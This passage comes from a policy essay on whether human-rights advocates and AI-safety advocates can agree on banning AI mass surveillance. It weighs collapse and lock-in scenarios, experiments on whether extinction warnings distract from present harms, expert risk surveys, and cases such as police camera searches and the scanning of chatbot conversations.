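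Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is everywhere. People resist, governments respond with still more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread among people who already distrust each other and their governments, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

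She considers it a mistake to treat privacy and discrimination risks as separate from existential risk. If she is right, people who work on privacy and discrimination are already helping to prevent an existential catastrophe, and the rights camp wouldn't have to change what it does or accept any forecast about superintelligence.

However, this unites the camps against a different catastrophe from lock-in. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, surveillance helps make society so fragile that it collapses, whereas the lock-in argument is that surveillance allows a regime to last forever. Both could happen if a dictator took power after the collapse, but finding her scenario convincing isn't a reason to expect permanent tyranny.

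Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without dooming humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks now spread quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be irreversible, because most economies recovered within a few years.

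She also accepts that it is hard to predict how small harms will accumulate, but thinks this is a reason to monitor them and simulate how they interact. Until somebody does this successfully, the theory gives little help with priorities. Even if almost every social harm adds to existential risk, a campaigner still doesn't know whether stopping a face-recognition contract would reduce that risk more than preventing job losses.

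### Rights don't depend on forecasts

If historians proved that every surveillance state will fall within thirty years, a safety advocate who opposed surveillance because it might be permanent would have to find another reason or work on something else. Global Partners Digital's position would not change. It wants red lines where the harm is inherent in a system's purpose and no safeguard is sufficient, and a system built to follow everybody harms people however long it lasts.

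The risk argument can also support mass surveillance over a ban. In the earlier comparison of the two risks, surveillance became the better option when the chance of devastation rose from 2% to 20%. Someone who opposes surveillance only on grounds of risk could therefore change sides after reading a convincing report about homemade plagues, without changing their values. Bostrom's argument is an example of how concern about catastrophe can lead to support for surveillance.

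Human-rights law also allows some weighing, because governments may restrict rights such as privacy if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. If a government could prove that only monitoring everyone would stop a plague, it would have a case, even if Global Partners Digital would reject it. Comparing total risks requires only a best guess about which total is smaller, but under human-rights law the government would have to prove that the monitoring was necessary, and anyone monitored could challenge it.

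The camps may also disagree about whom to help first. Suppose a foundation can afford one of two campaigns. One would certainly free 10,000 people from abusive monitoring this year. The other would reduce the chance of a permanent tyranny by one in a million. If that tyranny would rule eight billion people in each of ten generations, the second campaign is expected to spare

80 billion × 0.000001 = 80,000 people.

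On these invented numbers, someone who only counts expected victims should fund the second campaign, although it will almost certainly help nobody. The 10,000 people being monitored now could reasonably object to losing out to people who may never exist. Roytburg and Miller call this kind of postponement "deferred justice."

Some critics therefore distrust the safety camp whatever policy it supports. In a *Wired* essay, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru accused effective altruism of promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, has shaped much of the work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh notes that prominent writers on existential risk, including Bostrom and Ord, often hold views such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and that people who work on AI's present harms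 may find these views objectionable or irrelevant. Agreement on surveillance won't do much to reassure people who think an ally's ethics could justify sacrificing living people for hypothetical ones.

This criticism applies to only part of the safety camp. People can fear a dictatorship that lasts for the rest of their own lives without caring about the distant future. Present and future victims of surveillance also have unusually similar interests. Dismantling the system in Xinjiang would free people who are suffering now and remove one of the places where a government is learning how to control a population with AI.

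Better technology may also be pushing the camps closer together. Ball observes that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed it doesn't work as intended. Critics could point to innocent people whom the police had misunderstood, or to agencies with more data than they could analyse. As AI improves, these objections get weaker, and the remaining objection is that no government should have so much power over its people. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights now survive "solely on the basis of the good fortune of incompetence". The safety camp has a similar fear, although Lazar's point doesn't depend on tyranny being permanent.

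### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Another common complaint is that talking about the end of the world takes attention away from people AI is already harming. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. We should care about both, but that doesn't guarantee funding for both.

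*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk must have certain effects, such as more hype and investment in AI, and those effects must then distract people. The paper gives reasons to doubt both steps. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the increased investment. Warnings could distract people, according to the paper, if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current harms. Warnings about AI surveillance mostly don't fit that description, because governments are already using it.

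*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the complaint with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and short texts about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

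The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower the ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second study, in which the existential headlines reduced people's estimate of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested, this reduction just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The third study, which was larger but included only Americans, found a small increase that could easily have been due to chance. Existential headlines may therefore distract people from immediate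 harms in some circumstances, but the experiments don't show this consistently.

The experiments also measured how highly people rate dangers, and a person can give two dangers nine out of ten, while a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Mass surveillance was not among the dangers that came up at every *Global Call* workshop, which may be a case of institutional distraction, though there are other possible explanations.

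Some people who once worried that fears about future AI would distract from its present harms have publicly joined the safety camp. Hoes and Gilardi trace this worry to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Crawford has since signed the *Global Call*, which lists engineered pandemics and loss of human control as well as human-rights violations.

The safety camp also has a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in finding better messages. If they are right, a safety advocate who wants a surveillance ban may do better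 to describe a neighbour arrested at a protest than an eternal dictatorship. But the public would then support the ban mainly because of the rights argument rather than the risk of lock-in.

### What experts worry about

Surveys show that many AI researchers take catastrophe seriously, but it is harder to tell how many are thinking of tyranny. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It conducted the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them.

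The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Only one in ten of the people invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since these companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

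This 10% isn't an estimate of the risk of permanent tyranny. Respondents may have disagreed about whether a surveillance state counts as a loss of human power, since its rulers keep theirs. Two people who both answered 10% could be worried about different things, and only one of them might see any point in a surveillance ban.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, gives a more direct answer. Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%. Disinformation had 22.1% and dangerous AI capabilities had 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

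Concern about concentrated power is about as common among these experts as concern about dangerous capabilities, which gives the two camps something to discuss. But more than three-quarters of the experts left concentrated power out of their top three. A person can also worry about it because a few companies may dominate the economy, without thinking about secret police. The question covered only five years, so we can't tell from the answers whether any of the experts expected the concentration to be permanent.

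### Three cases

The reasons each camp gives imply judgments about particular uses of AI. The table presents three cases, each in two versions. Individual members of either camp may well disagree with the judgments.

| Use of AI | Rights view | Safety view |
|---|---|---|
| With a warrant, police compare a suspect's photo with their records of convicted people | Accept, if the software is accurate for every group | Accept |
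| With a warrant, police look for the suspect through every live camera in a city | Reject | Reject |
| An intelligence agency reads all messages in a hostile country | Reject | Divided |
| The agency monitors only that country's weapons laboratories | Accept, if necessary and proportionate | Accept |
| An AI company blocks answers that would help with a weapon and keeps no record | Accept | Accept, but may want more |
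| The company scans every chat and reports suspicious users to the police | Reject without strict legal limits | Accept, if the danger is great enough |

Rights and safety advocates can both oppose the search for the suspect through live cameras, but for different reasons. A rights advocate objects because the software examines passers-by who have done nothing to justify it. A safety advocate may not mind a single search much, but worries about what a later government would do with the camera network.

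The rights and safety camps' reasons for opposing surveillance diverge if the software often misidentifies members of one ethnic group and engineers then eliminate the errors. The police can say they have dealt with the discrimination, but the more accurate software gives safety advocates more to fear. A rights group that had campaigned mainly about bias would have to decide whether it objected to the surveillance itself.

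Spying on foreigners divides the camps more openly. Rights advocates object to reading every message in Iran for the same reason they object to reading every message in Ohio. The safety camp's position depends on its guess about which tyranny is more likely. Someone who mainly fears that an autocracy will get ahead in AI may want democracies to know as much as possible about it, and Amodei's plan seems to leave room for this. Someone who mainly fears a coup in a democracy will worry that an intelligence agency could turn its surveillance software on its own country.

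If the agency watches only weapons laboratories, most of the disagreement disappears. The monitoring affects far fewer people, there is a specific reason to suspect them, and the information is more relevant to preventing a catastrophe. Broader surveillance mainly adds information about ordinary people, which the rights camp wants to protect and a future dictator would want.

Chats with AI are the hardest case, because the safety camp has a strong reason to want monitoring at home. Suppose an AI company has 500 million users, of whom 20 are planning a biological attack. Its software catches 15 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, which is 5,000 people. If each attack had a 1% chance of killing a million people, stopping 15 would save 150,000 lives on average. Someone who cares only about expected deaths will think this easily justifies having strangers read 5,000 innocent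 people's conversations.

A rights advocate would ask whether scanning is necessary. If the AI can refuse to help with a weapon, the company may not need to know who asked. If refusals don't work because a plotter can ask for the information in harmless-looking pieces, there is a better case for keeping records and looking for patterns. And if the plotter can download another model and run it at home, scanning may not catch anyone competent. These questions are about how AI and its users behave, so evidence could bring the two camps closer on them.

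Evidence can't settle what to do if the scanning would save a great many lives and the rights camp still considers it wrong. Some safety advocates would then support the surveillance, and some rights advocates would accept it under strict conditions. Others in each camp would oppose it, either because they regard the right as absolute or because they fear what the next government would do with the records.

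An alliance could prepare for this by negotiating the exceptions before anyone needs them. For example, the two camps might agree that a company may report a user only for planning mass killing, that a court must approve any search of past conversations, and that the power expires after a year unless lawmakers renew it. If they couldn't agree even on that, they would at least know where Stix and Maas's kind of agreement would fail, and could still campaign together for the part of the ban that forbids a government from using AI to find its critics.
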